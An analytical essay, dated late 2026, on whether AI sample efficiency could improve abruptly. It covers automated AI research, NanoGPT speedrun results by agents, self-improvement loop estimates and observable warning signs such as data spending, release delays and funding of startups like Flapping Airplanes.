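Sample efficiency could cross a threshold of this kind in ordinary office work. Suppose a supervisor will correct the same mistake five times before giving up on an assistant, and an AI system currently needs 500 corrections. If its sample efficiency improves threefold a year, it will need only five after a little over four years. Its ability to learn will then become useful to her for the first time, and it will behave like a promising new employee. If other supervisors will tolerate between three and ten corrections, nearly all of them would start to find the system's learning useful within a period of about thirteen months. At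 1.24-fold a year, the most that newer recipes achieved in small-scale pretraining, going from 500 corrections to five would take about 21 years, and the supervisors' change of mind would be spread over more than five years.

Patel's "huge discontinuity in the value of the models" is closer to a threshold effect than to a sudden discovery, since he expects a broken early version of on-the-job learning to come first. A threshold effect requires neither an overhang of chips nor a breakthrough. Researchers could also anticipate it by measuring each year how many corrections a model needs, whereas a sudden discovery has no trend to extrapolate.

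When AI crosses the threshold, it might already be far better than a person in other ways. Models already know more than any employee and work faster, and a developer can copy them. AI Impacts calls this the argument from uneven skills and illustrates it with self-driving cars. By the time a car is safe enough to drive alone in every situation, it may be much better than a person at noticing bicycles, so bicycle accidents could fall sharply when such cars become common.

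AI Impacts answers that new technology rarely has to replace a person all at once. People can use it for the parts of a job it does well, which spreads the benefit over the years before it can do the whole job. Programmers used coding models this way long before the models could handle a project unsupervised. The effect of a breakthrough should be most abrupt in jobs that are hard to divide, such as looking after a client's affairs for years, where an assistant that remembers nothing from one day to the next is of little use even for part of the work.

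## Automated research as the route to the advance

If AI systems took over AI research, they might find the sample-efficient algorithm themselves. The leading developers can already automate common office tasks by training on enormous numbers of examples. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on data, Patel writes that for jobs that keep producing unfamiliar problems, these developers intend to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency.

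Patel asks whether systems that learn so inefficiently can solve the remaining research problems, and he leaves the answer to a later essay. A process doesn't have to learn efficiently to find an efficient learner, since evolution produced the human learning algorithm by trial and error. An automated researcher needs ideas, a way to test them and enough judgment to recognise a promising result. But learning to do research may take more data than developers have.

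### Forethought's four routes

Forethought argued in September 2026 that the plan would probably work. It dates the start of a software intelligence explosion to the point when a company's AI systems alone would make as much progress as its human researchers would without any AI developed after 2020. Because people and AI complement each other, the company might then progress ten times as fast as its researchers could alone.

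A lack of data could delay that starting point. Forethought concedes that developers have plenty of code to train on but few examples of good research judgment. If skills learned through reinforcement learning keep transferring poorly, developers might have to record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. The shortage would then delay the systems that are supposed to end it. However, developers are better placed to produce this data for AI research than for any other occupation, because the work happens on their own computers and they can see where an AI system goes wrong.

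Once automated research is under way, Forethought sees four routes to human-level sample efficiency. The most direct is better training algorithms, since an explosion would compress many years of progress into one. But Forethought is unsure how much the sample efficiency of training language models has improved so far, or whether this route would reach the human level.

That admission matters because forecasts of an explosion extrapolate from falling compute requirements, and data requirements may have fallen much more slowly. In the small-scale comparison of public recipes, sample efficiency rose at most 1.24-fold a year. Compressing ten years of progress at that rate into one would yield a gain of about ninefold, too little to close even a fifty-fold gap.

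The second route is stronger in-context learning, which already needs far fewer examples than training does. The best evidence for it is GPT-6 Astra's performance on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Forethought expects that learning a whole job this way would require "neuralese", in which a model keeps its working notes as internal numbers instead of words and can build up new concepts as it goes, and thinks this is likely to work. The model wouldn't need to change its weights, so it would avoid catastrophic forgetting, but developers would still need a way to pool what separate copies had learned.

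Synthetic data could also help by reducing the amount of real-world data a model needs to learn a job, which is the amount that matters. A model that learned from ten real invoices and a million synthetic ones would count as very sample-efficient. Forethought cites the Atari agent EfficientZero as an example, though an office is much harder to simulate than a game. Good synthetic data also becomes harder to make as AI improves. Developers now get much of their best data from human experts and human-built software, but an AI system that had surpassed the experts would have to create better examples than any that exist. Forethought expects this difficulty to slow progress but not stop it.

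The last route is a massive parallel search for a new paradigm outside today's deep learning. It has the largest potential gain and the least evidence behind it.

### Whether the algorithm would work outside the data centre

Automated researchers would develop these methods mostly on digital tasks, so the methods might not carry over to the many kinds of economic work that are physical or messy. Forethought answers that this worry comes from confusing trained networks with learning algorithms. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game from scratch. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control.

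These examples are somewhat selective, since people remember AlphaZero and the transformer partly because they spread to other problems. The gains in Atari agents mostly did not carry over to other tasks. AlphaZero's games also have exact rules and an undisputed winner, which few jobs have.

Forethought argues that a developer could look for learning methods using coding and mathematics problems, then test whether they transfer to World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems. The developer could discard the methods that failed and try again. The human brain's algorithm transferred to accounting even though evolution never selected for accounting ability.

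It is easier to test whether a method transfers to other tasks than whether it transfers to larger models. A method with a steeper scaling curve may show no advantage on small models, so an automated researcher that screened ideas on small models would discard it. Gundlach and colleagues traced most past gains to changes that help more at larger scale, so finding further gains could require expensive experiments, however many ideas the AI has.

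### The paradigm tax

Forethought also identifies a problem that automated researchers would create for themselves by inventing new techniques. Today's models understand the transformer because they trained on millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and code files that use it. No such material would exist for a replacement that an AI system had just invented. The system might therefore match human researchers when using techniques it learned in training, but do worse than them when using techniques it has just discovered. Forethought calls this loss of capability a "paradigm tax".

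One remedy is to add write-ups of the new technique to the training data, but a model with poor sample efficiency needs a large and varied collection of them, whereas a person could learn from a few papers. Developers could have AI systems generate the collection, but this takes compute, and models often learn less well from AI-written text than from human text. Developers could also improve in-context learning so that a model could work from a write-up directly.

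Forethought thinks training won't become as sample-efficient as human learning until late in the explosion, so developers would face the tax while still looking for the algorithm that would remove it. The tax would also be largest for the most unfamiliar methods. A better setting for weight decay needs no new literature, but a learner resembling the human cortex would need a great deal. Forethought notes that developers might avoid some promising techniques for this reason, which would narrow the search.

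It still predicts that progress will accelerate, because a similar handicap at every stage lengthens each step without changing whether successive steps get shorter. It calls it unlikely that data problems would make the explosion take more than twice as long, though this estimate is a judgment, not a measurement. But the handicap affects understanding, and a system could stumble on a working algorithm before it understood why it worked. The next generation of models, trained with that algorithm, could learn from a handful of papers.

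### What agents have contributed to learning algorithms

The NanoGPT speedrun is the best public record of AI agents improving how models learn. It reverses Slowrun's rules by letting entrants use as much text as they like and ranking them by how quickly they train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

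METR, an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, sorted these records by how original their ideas were. Four credited an AI agent alongside a person, and all were shallow or moderate changes that borrowed or adapted existing ideas. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which people had missed. Human entrants had produced some deeper ideas, including Muon, a method for updating weights that developers later used in large models such as Kimi K2. But four records are too few to show that agents' ideas are less deep, because a random sample of recent human records looks much the same. Shallow and moderate changes account for a 21-fold speedup, and deeper ones for only the remaining 1.5-fold.

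METR (2026) tested what agents can do alone by giving six models the March 2026 version of the code, with up to $10,000 and five days each. It estimated from interviews and code changes that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, while two older models made no improvement that held up on retesting. METR also calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people would have made the same improvement. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If each 1% cost $1,000 instead of $2,500, both horizons would fall below $200.

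The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two models' ideas but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares this kind of agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging fruit. In the paper's model, agents beat people on small budgets and fall behind on large ones, because a second run finds mostly the same improvements as the first.

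Another track of the speedrun comes closer to measuring sample efficiency. It counts how many training steps a model needs to reach the target loss and lets entrants change little besides the optimizer (the rule for updating weights), its schedule and the starting weights. If each step uses the same amount of text, fewer steps mean less text. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents that could see earlier entries made about 10,000 runs and reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

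People had lowered the record to 2,600 steps by the time of Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which tested 18 models without internet access. Each model started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps. The table shows the best run from each of several models, with the gain in sample efficiency calculated from the step counts.

| Entrant | Steps | Gain over baseline | Time taken |
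|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 1.02-fold | 1.1 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 1.08-fold | 6.1 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 1.13-fold | 2.9 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 1.21-fold | 8.7 days |
| Human record | 2,600 | 1.27-fold | not measured |

The best agent took under nine days to make most of the gain that people had made. But reaching a fifty-fold improvement would take about 21 successive gains of that size, and later gains are usually harder to find. Prime Intellect found that no run produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models had similar ideas, and the best ones did better because they experimented more carefully. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad result, while Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that each made results worse alone but improved them together.

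Careful experimentation is a large part of research, and models improved at it quickly. However, GPT-5.5, among the strongest in METR's test, finished near the bottom of this one. The results support Forethought's first route much better than its fourth, because agents are getting good at improving a known kind of learner but nobody has yet shown one inventing a different kind.

### What the laboratories report

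AI companies' own accounts describe much larger effects, but they mostly measure how much researchers use AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company went from chatbots that wrote short snippets of code to agents that write and edit entire files. Citing that account, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also cites OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

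None of these figures measures how many better algorithms resulted. The most relevant measure is productivity, and Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Better AI can speed up research, which makes better AI. Whether progress then keeps accelerating without more staff or chips depends on the strength of that loop, which Cunningham and colleagues express as a product of three quantities:

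(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

The first term is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the term is set to 1. Capability is measured with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and the last term is estimated at 6.5, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the index. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

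The estimate of the actual figure assumes that Claude had no effect on productivity in February 2025 and a fourfold effect 16 points later. That works out at about 9% a point, which is below the threshold even though the fourfold estimate is generous. With a twofold effect it would be about 4%.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list published rates of algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort still triples each year, a tenfold rate lowers the threshold to between 7% and 8%, and the fourfold estimate would then mean that the loop already sustains itself. A 1.5-fold rate raises the threshold above 40%. The 9% is also an average over a year or more, and the latest models probably add more per point than the early ones did. Two of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say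 they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

Limited compute could weaken the loop whatever the current figure is. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. Thousands of automated researchers would compete for the chips used for experiments. Forethought accepts that an explosion might not happen if much of past algorithmic progress depended on growing compute.

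The loop could also run without producing a sample-efficient learner. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow skills, such as optimizing code against a benchmark, from the broad ones most jobs require. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the compute. If agents make one part infinitely efficient but can't improve the other, training still needs half the original compute, and progress stalls. The researchers expect agents to help most where results are easy to check, and think agents may miss major breakthroughs in how to learn efficiently in new environments. But they suggest that a narrow system trying to improve its benchmark score might happen to find an algorithm that learns from little data and updates its weights while in use.

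Slowrun gives some support to the second possibility. It reduces sample efficiency to a single number that a program can check within about an hour, and agents do best with targets of this kind. Confirming that a method works at frontier scale, or in a real job, would still be slow and expensive.

### An advance inside an acceleration

If automated researchers do find the algorithm, AI will probably already be improving unusually fast, so the jump would look smaller. If they made algorithmic progress ten times as fast as the usual threefold a year, on a fixed stock of chips, effective compute would grow about 59,000-fold a year. A thousandfold gain in sample efficiency at no extra compute would then equal seven to eight months of progress, compared with two and a half years at the present rate.

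Outsiders might not be able to distinguish the advance from other progress, because a developer would probably release it in a model that also contained dozens of other improvements. Someone who extrapolated from the years before automated research would see a very large jump, but most of it would come from the overall acceleration of research. The exception is the lucky discovery that Cunningham and colleagues describe. If an agent found the algorithm before research had sped up much, the jump would stand out and might itself start the acceleration.

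Byrnes expects language models to remain ordinary research tools. In his scenario, people make the decisive discovery while the rest of AI progresses at its usual pace, so no earlier acceleration makes the advance less noticeable. The speedrun experiments produced no fundamentally new method, which fits his view but also fits the view that agents are at an early stage. Byrnes also expects a small group to have the algorithm first, whereas under the developers' plan it would appear inside a company that already had some of the largest clusters and could use it at full scale at once.

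## What would be seen beforehand

An advance made by automated researchers inside a large company would leave different traces from one made by a few people with a small model. Outsiders might notice an advance in published experiments, what AI developers buy and charge, or where researchers go to work. A trace is a useful warning only if it appears before the new method has delivered most of its gain and rarely appears for other reasons.

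### Eight signs and their readings

The readings in the table are from late 2026, and the warning times are rough judgments.

| What to measure | Latest reading | Change that would count | How it could mislead | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in sample efficiency on fixed collections of text of several sizes | About fivefold from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens; up to 12.9-fold on 100 million | A gain that rises with each tenfold increase in text, without a matching rise in compute | Extra compute, or tuning to the test text | One to several years |
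| One method's effect on both a frontier-size model and a few hundred expert examples | Best public test used 4 billion tokens of mathematics | The same large saving in both places | A weak baseline | Months |
| Practice needed to master new software, games or robots | Fewer moves than people in small games, but no lasting learning | Lasting skill from a human-sized amount of practice on unrelated tasks | Earlier practice on similar tasks | Months to two years |
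| Spending on expert examples and training environments | Rising, by suppliers' accounts | A fall across many suppliers while new skills keep arriving | AI-written examples replacing human ones | Weeks to months |
| What developers offer for the right to train on sessions | GitHub trains on individual plans unless users opt out | Large discounts for businesses, or the best model only for those who share | Ordinary training also uses sessions | Little |
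| Time between internal use and release | Four months for Anthropic's Mythos | A few weeks at several companies | Competition or safety checks | Little |
| How far open models trail closed ones | About four months | A lag of over a year between developers with similar compute | Imitation hides a lead, and withholding models widens it | None |
| Money, hiring and secrecy at new research companies | $1 billion for Flapping Airplanes in October | A result that outsiders can check | Investors pay for hopes | Unknown |

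### A gain that grows with the amount of text

The most informative early sign would be a method whose advantage grows with the amount of text, because it would have a steeper data exponent than present models. Such a method could look bad at first. A method with an exponent of 0.35 that matched present ones at a billion tokens would be only 0.56 times as sample-efficient at 100 million, so it would lose a contest such as Slowrun, which uses a collection of that size. It would be 1.8 times as sample-efficient at 10 billion tokens and 3.2 times at 100 billion.

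Outsiders should look for results at three or more dataset sizes, each ten times the last. Kim and colleagues' gain stayed just above fivefold between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens, but that is only an eightfold range.

Testing the recipe on much more text would quickly become expensive. Q Labs paid about $1.90 per chip-hour for its opening Slowrun entry. At that price, with the chips running at full speed, the full recipe would cost roughly $180,000 on 10 billion tokens. The recipe enlarges the models in proportion to the text, so each tenfold increase in text multiplies the cost by a hundred, and a trillion tokens would cost nearly $2 billion.

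A method that needed no extra compute would be much cheaper to check. Training a model with 5 billion weights on one pass through 100 billion tokens would cost about $1,600 on the same assumptions. Even if real chips ran at a third of full speed, a university group could afford it. So the methods that would create a compute overhang would also be the easiest for outsiders to test, provided the inventors publish them.

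Results from small public contests need to be read with caution. METR (2026) warns that a contest's record shows only the ideas that worked, not how many people and agents tried and failed. It also expects training a model with 124 million weights to look very different from what matters above 100 billion. Persistent searching can also produce a new record. Prime Intellect's agents used about 14,000 chip-hours to cut the steps needed in the NanoGPT speedrun by 2%.

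A method that kept its advantage at larger scales would still need to work on scarce expert data. The cleanest test would be to train copies of the same pretrained model with the old and new methods, using the same few hundred worked examples, then compare them on problems absent from their training data. A developer could run this test privately within days, so the public might learn the result only when the developer bought fewer examples or released a better model.

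### Practice with something new

The most striking result of 2026 came from ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as a typical person but retained nothing it had learned after the session. Equivalent evidence that a model could learn a job would require a test of lasting learning. Testers could choose an accounting program released after the model's training ended and count how many corrected tasks the model needed to match a new employee after her first week. They could then test the model again the next morning in a fresh session, without notes. Repeating this with several unrelated programs would make it harder for a developer to prepare the model for the test.

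A fixed exam would be a poor measure of how quickly an AI learns. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that an AI that keeps learning might not understand something on the day of the test but figure it out later. Its score would then show only what it knew that day.

Robotics companies are pursuing both sample-efficient learning and large-scale data collection. Machenta raised $40 million in October 2026 to teach robots a task from a single demonstration (Dina, 2026, *Machenta’s $40M seed bets robots can learn without real-world data*). Three months earlier, microagi had raised $55 million. Its data arm pays 20,000 people in 15 countries to film themselves working (Stanciuc, 2026, *An F1 aerodynamicist just raised $55m to teach factory robots*). If each filmed for an hour a day, the company would collect 100,000 hours in five days, more than a sixteen-year-old has been awake.

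The number of demonstrations a robot needs to learn a task may leave out most of its practice. If a robot learned from one demonstration after rehearsing a million similar movements in simulation, its designers would have replaced real data with simulated data. That is valuable, but it would help little with tasks that nobody can simulate well. A fair count would include every hour of real or simulated practice on similar tasks.

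An AI that needs a lot of data to learn could also gain skills quickly if many copies gathered the data at once. A reply under Patel's December 2025 essay describes a company's AI agents as a collective that identifies the skills it lacks, builds practice environments and trains on them. The collective might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still learn a job sooner, because tens of thousands of copies would gather it. According to the reply, this wouldn't work for winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. Rapid gains in skill are therefore weak evidence of sample efficiency in jobs with plenty of repetition, but better evidence where each case is rare, such as running a merger or rescuing a failing school.

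### What developers buy

A whole industry sells AI developers reinforcement learning environments, which are practice versions of tasks such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. In December 2025 Patel argued that this practice would soon be pointless if models were about to learn on the job, and that AGI was not imminent if they weren't. He quotes Beren Millidge, who compares the billions of dollars spent on doctors' and scientists' worked examples to the era of expert systems, when companies paid experts to write their reasoning directly into programs. The spending made Millidge expect powerful AI slightly later.

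By this measure, the advance did not look close in 2026. Deccan AI, which sells expert examples, tests and training environments, claims it grew tenfold in 2025 and works with most of the seven largest American technology companies (Silicon Valley Daily, *Deccan AI Reels in $25 Million to Build Super-Accurate AI*, 2026). BeatpulseLabs, which prepares music, speech and video data, reported tenfold revenue growth in the first half of 2026 (Tech.eu, *BeatpulseLabs raises $1.8M pre-seed to scale AI training data*, 2026). Investors put $24 million into Mundo, which supplies sensory data and tools to AI companies (Nichols, *Mundo announces $24 million USD to help tackle AI’s “next frontier”*, 2026).

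These figures come from sellers who were raising money, and fast growth from a small base is weak evidence about total spending. The Tech Portal's *Deccan AI secures $25Mn led by A91 Partners* (2026) notes that Deccan only started in October 2024. It describes the company's million contributors as ranging from students to specialists, whereas Silicon Valley Daily calls them all domain experts. Total spending would be a better measure. The Tech Portal repeats a projection that the data-labelling market will exceed $6 billion by 2030. If the market were well below that path while models kept gaining new skills, that would be a meaningful surprise.

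Patel's inference is good for a few months ahead but much weaker beyond that. Suppose a set of examples costs $10 million and the improved model earns an extra $5 million a month. The examples pay for themselves in two months, so a developer that expected a breakthrough in a year would still buy them. Spending also reflects only what buyers expect. If an unknown group were about to find the algorithm, the large companies would keep ordering examples until they heard about it.

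Patel concedes that it makes sense to train common skills, such as using a browser, into a model once instead of having every copy learn them separately. Purchases of training for these skills would continue even if models learned quickly. Orders for training in narrow skills are better evidence of how quickly models learn, because a good learner could pick those skills up from the customer.

A more efficient learner might not reduce spending on training data. If a skill takes 2,000 examples at $100 each, teaching it costs $200,000. A learner that needs only 20 examples per skill could learn a hundred skills for the same money, and a developer might choose to teach it all hundred. Total spending would then stay the same despite a hundredfold gain in sample efficiency. Spending could also fall without any such gain if AI systems wrote the examples and environments. The number of human examples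 bought per skill wouldn't depend on how many skills developers teach, but developers rarely publish it.

### Prices, release dates and open models

Companies would compete harder for users' sessions if models learned from them efficiently. In August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast predicted discounts for customers who share their sessions and shorter delays before release. Either change could happen without a breakthrough. Cursor already trains on its users' sessions with an inefficient learner, and a developer may cut prices to win business. Such offers would also probably follow a working method, so they would reveal to rivals and customers an advance the developer already had.

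In 2026, OpenAI decided to retire its fine-tuning service, which let customers train a version of a model on their own examples, according to Latent Space's *The End of Finetuning*. Latent Space thinks a severe chip shortage would explain the decision, but also that most AI engineers were already moving away from fine-tuning. The decision is only a small piece of evidence of a move away from training models for individual customers, because OpenAI could still be planning a better replacement.

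The delay before release is a more ambiguous sign. Patel expects developers to shorten it, but Byrnes expects them to lengthen it for the brain-like AI he describes, because training would need so little compute that they would feel little pressure for revenue, and engineers preparing a release could be improving the model instead. A shorter delay would support Patel's version of the forecast, while a longer one would fit both Byrnes's version and ordinary caution.

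The lag between leading models and open ones would be the last sign to change. It might stay at four months even after a large secret gain in sample efficiency, because competitors can train on a leading model's answers. If the lag widened to a year, outsiders would have to rule out a chip shortage and a decision by the leaders to keep their best models private before crediting such a gain.

### Companies founded to learn from less data

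Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory founded in late 2025, is the best-funded company devoted to the problem, and it has no product. Stanciuc's *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (2026) reports that it raised $180 million in January 2026 and $1 billion in October at a valuation of $6 billion. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. After adjusting for how much more widely models read, the gap is far smaller, between fifty and a few thousand times. The company is considering new loss functions and possibly a replacement for gradient descent, the step-by-step method of adjusting a model's weights during training.

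Core Automation's founder, Jerry Tworek, has a more modest target of models that need a hundred times less data and learn continuously from experience. In January he was seeking $500 million to $1 billion in funding. If the method used no extra compute, a hundredfold gain would equal about 20 months of progress at recent rates. The company plans to start by automating its own research, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*.

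Tworek, who led the work on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, left the company after struggling to get resources for his next projects, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026). The Polish newspaper also reports that he disagreed with OpenAI's chief scientist about the direction of research. If OpenAI had been close to a sample-efficient algorithm in January, it would probably have given work like his more support. But he may simply have preferred a different route to the same goal.

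Other investors have backed related ideas. Stanciuc lists about $1 billion for Yann LeCun's AMI Labs and $200 million for Mirendil. She also mentions Flourish, which was reportedly seeking about $500 million for brain-inspired AI that uses less energy.

Funding is weak evidence of how near a result is. If success would make Flapping Airplanes worth $600 billion, a $6 billion valuation is consistent with about a 1% chance of success. The company is also now working on software that gets more performance out of Nvidia's chips. Co-founder Asher Spector told Bloomberg that a 10% gain per chip would be enormously valuable, but it would be worth far less than a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency. The chip work may simply be a way to make experiments cheaper, but it doesn't suggest that the larger gain is close.

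Hiring can mislead observers in both directions. Someone who followed well-known researchers would notice Tworek but might overlook Flapping Airplanes' staff. One of the company's investors writes in Sequoia's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* that the company believes young people have always unlocked fundamental science. He has met nearly every candidate it interviewed, an advantage outsiders don't have.

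Secrecy is now a weak sign of a breakthrough. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on nuclear fission had vanished from Western journals and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. He could notice their absence because physicists had been publishing freely. Flapping Airplanes has kept its research directions private, according to NeuronFeed's *flapping airplanes*, and the largest AI developers publish little about how they train their models, so outsiders could not tell secrecy about a breakthrough from ordinary trade secrecy.

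A reproducible result would be stronger evidence than any of this. Q Labs has published the clearest figures so far, though its gains are not the kind that would create an overhang.

### What was public before reasoning models

The release of reasoning models in September 2024 is a test of whether outsiders can read such signs, because several clues were public beforehand. In May 2023 OpenAI researchers published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which described training a model to judge each step of a mathematical solution. That July Noam Brown, known for programs that play poker and Diplomacy, joined OpenAI and announced that he would try to generalize the reasoning methods from those games.

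In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had written to the company's board about a project named Q*, which could solve grade-school mathematics problems. Some people at the company thought Q* might be a breakthrough, but Reuters could not verify its abilities. In July 2024 Reuters described an OpenAI project named Strawberry, which involved a special kind of training after pretraining. It compared the project to STaR, a Stanford method in which a model trains on its own successful reasoning. OpenAI released o1-preview two months later.

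Anyone who believed the reports had about ten months' notice to expect better reasoning from OpenAI at some point. The method was harder to guess. Many commentators thought the name Q* combined Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, with A*, a search algorithm. That guess was about half right, since OpenAI later described o1 as the product of large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's written reasoning. The comparison with STaR was closer, but it appeared only two months before the release. The clues gave almost no basis for predicting the date or the size of the gain, which an observer would need to tell a jump from an ordinary improvement.

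The useful clues were a published paper, a new employee's announcement and leaks. Benchmark scores gave no warning, because outsiders couldn't test the new model. Rivals then caught up quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025 and described its training method. This supports Patel's expectation that some developer will make initial progress on continual learning, and that others will work out the method from using the product and soon copy it.

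Similar hints about continual learning have a poorer record so far. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that researchers would solve it "in a satisfying way" during 2026. A year after Amodei's remark, Patel was still writing about continual learning as a future development. Insiders may know more than the public, but they can also be optimistic about their own field.

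Google's work on Nested Learning shows how a real advance can lead to a premature conclusion. Nested Learning lets some of a model's weights change quickly while others change slowly, and in November 2025 researchers welcomed it as a step toward continual learning. Its test model, HOPE, had at most 1.3 billion weights. The publication Transformer noted that Google measured how well the model avoided forgetting but didn't test whether it could acquire new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said the design probably just made the model forget a little less. An observer who had decided beforehand to wait for new skills at larger scale would not have warned of a breakthrough.

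### How long the warning might last

Byrnes expects almost no warning. In *Foom & Doom 1* he compares the new kind of AI, shortly before superintelligence, to probabilistic programming today. That branch of AI does well on a few benchmarks and has some commercial uses and enthusiastic supporters, but otherwise attracts little attention. An early version of the new AI might make money in robotics without anyone thinking of it as a path to AGI.

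On this view, commercial signs would give no warning until it was too late. The evidence would be in papers about toy models and in public code, often under labels such as "robustness" or "adaptability" that sound like safety research. One specific sign would be a working theory of the cortex. Byrnes says that there are dozens of conflicting theories of what its layers do, and that the simulations supporting them have no practical use. A simulation that learned a useful skill from very little experience would be a much better warning than another theory.

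In Greenblatt's view, weaker versions come first, which implies a longer warning. Patel expects even more gradual progress. In December 2025 he thought that some company would release a feature called continual learning in 2026, and that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He compares this to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers were still improving years later.

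One reader agreed with Byrnes that an efficient learner could improve very rapidly, but hoped that such systems would learn badly before they learned well, because people might take the danger seriously once they saw a machine learn. That depends on the early systems learning something people care about. A program that slowly learned an unfamiliar warehouse job would attract attention, but one that slowly learned an artificial puzzle probably wouldn't, especially if language models could already solve it.

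Somebody who took Byrnes's scenario seriously could test obscure methods before they become impressive. Suppose 500 papers a year report large gains in sample efficiency on toy tasks. If an engineer needed two weeks to adapt each method to ordinary text, the work would occupy about twenty engineers, and the chips for one modest run per method would cost roughly $1 million a year. Nearly all the methods would fail, and some good ones might not suit text. A success would also be hard to use safely. Publishing it would warn the public but also give every other laboratory the method, and Byrnes expects progress to become much faster once word gets out about how the new AI works.
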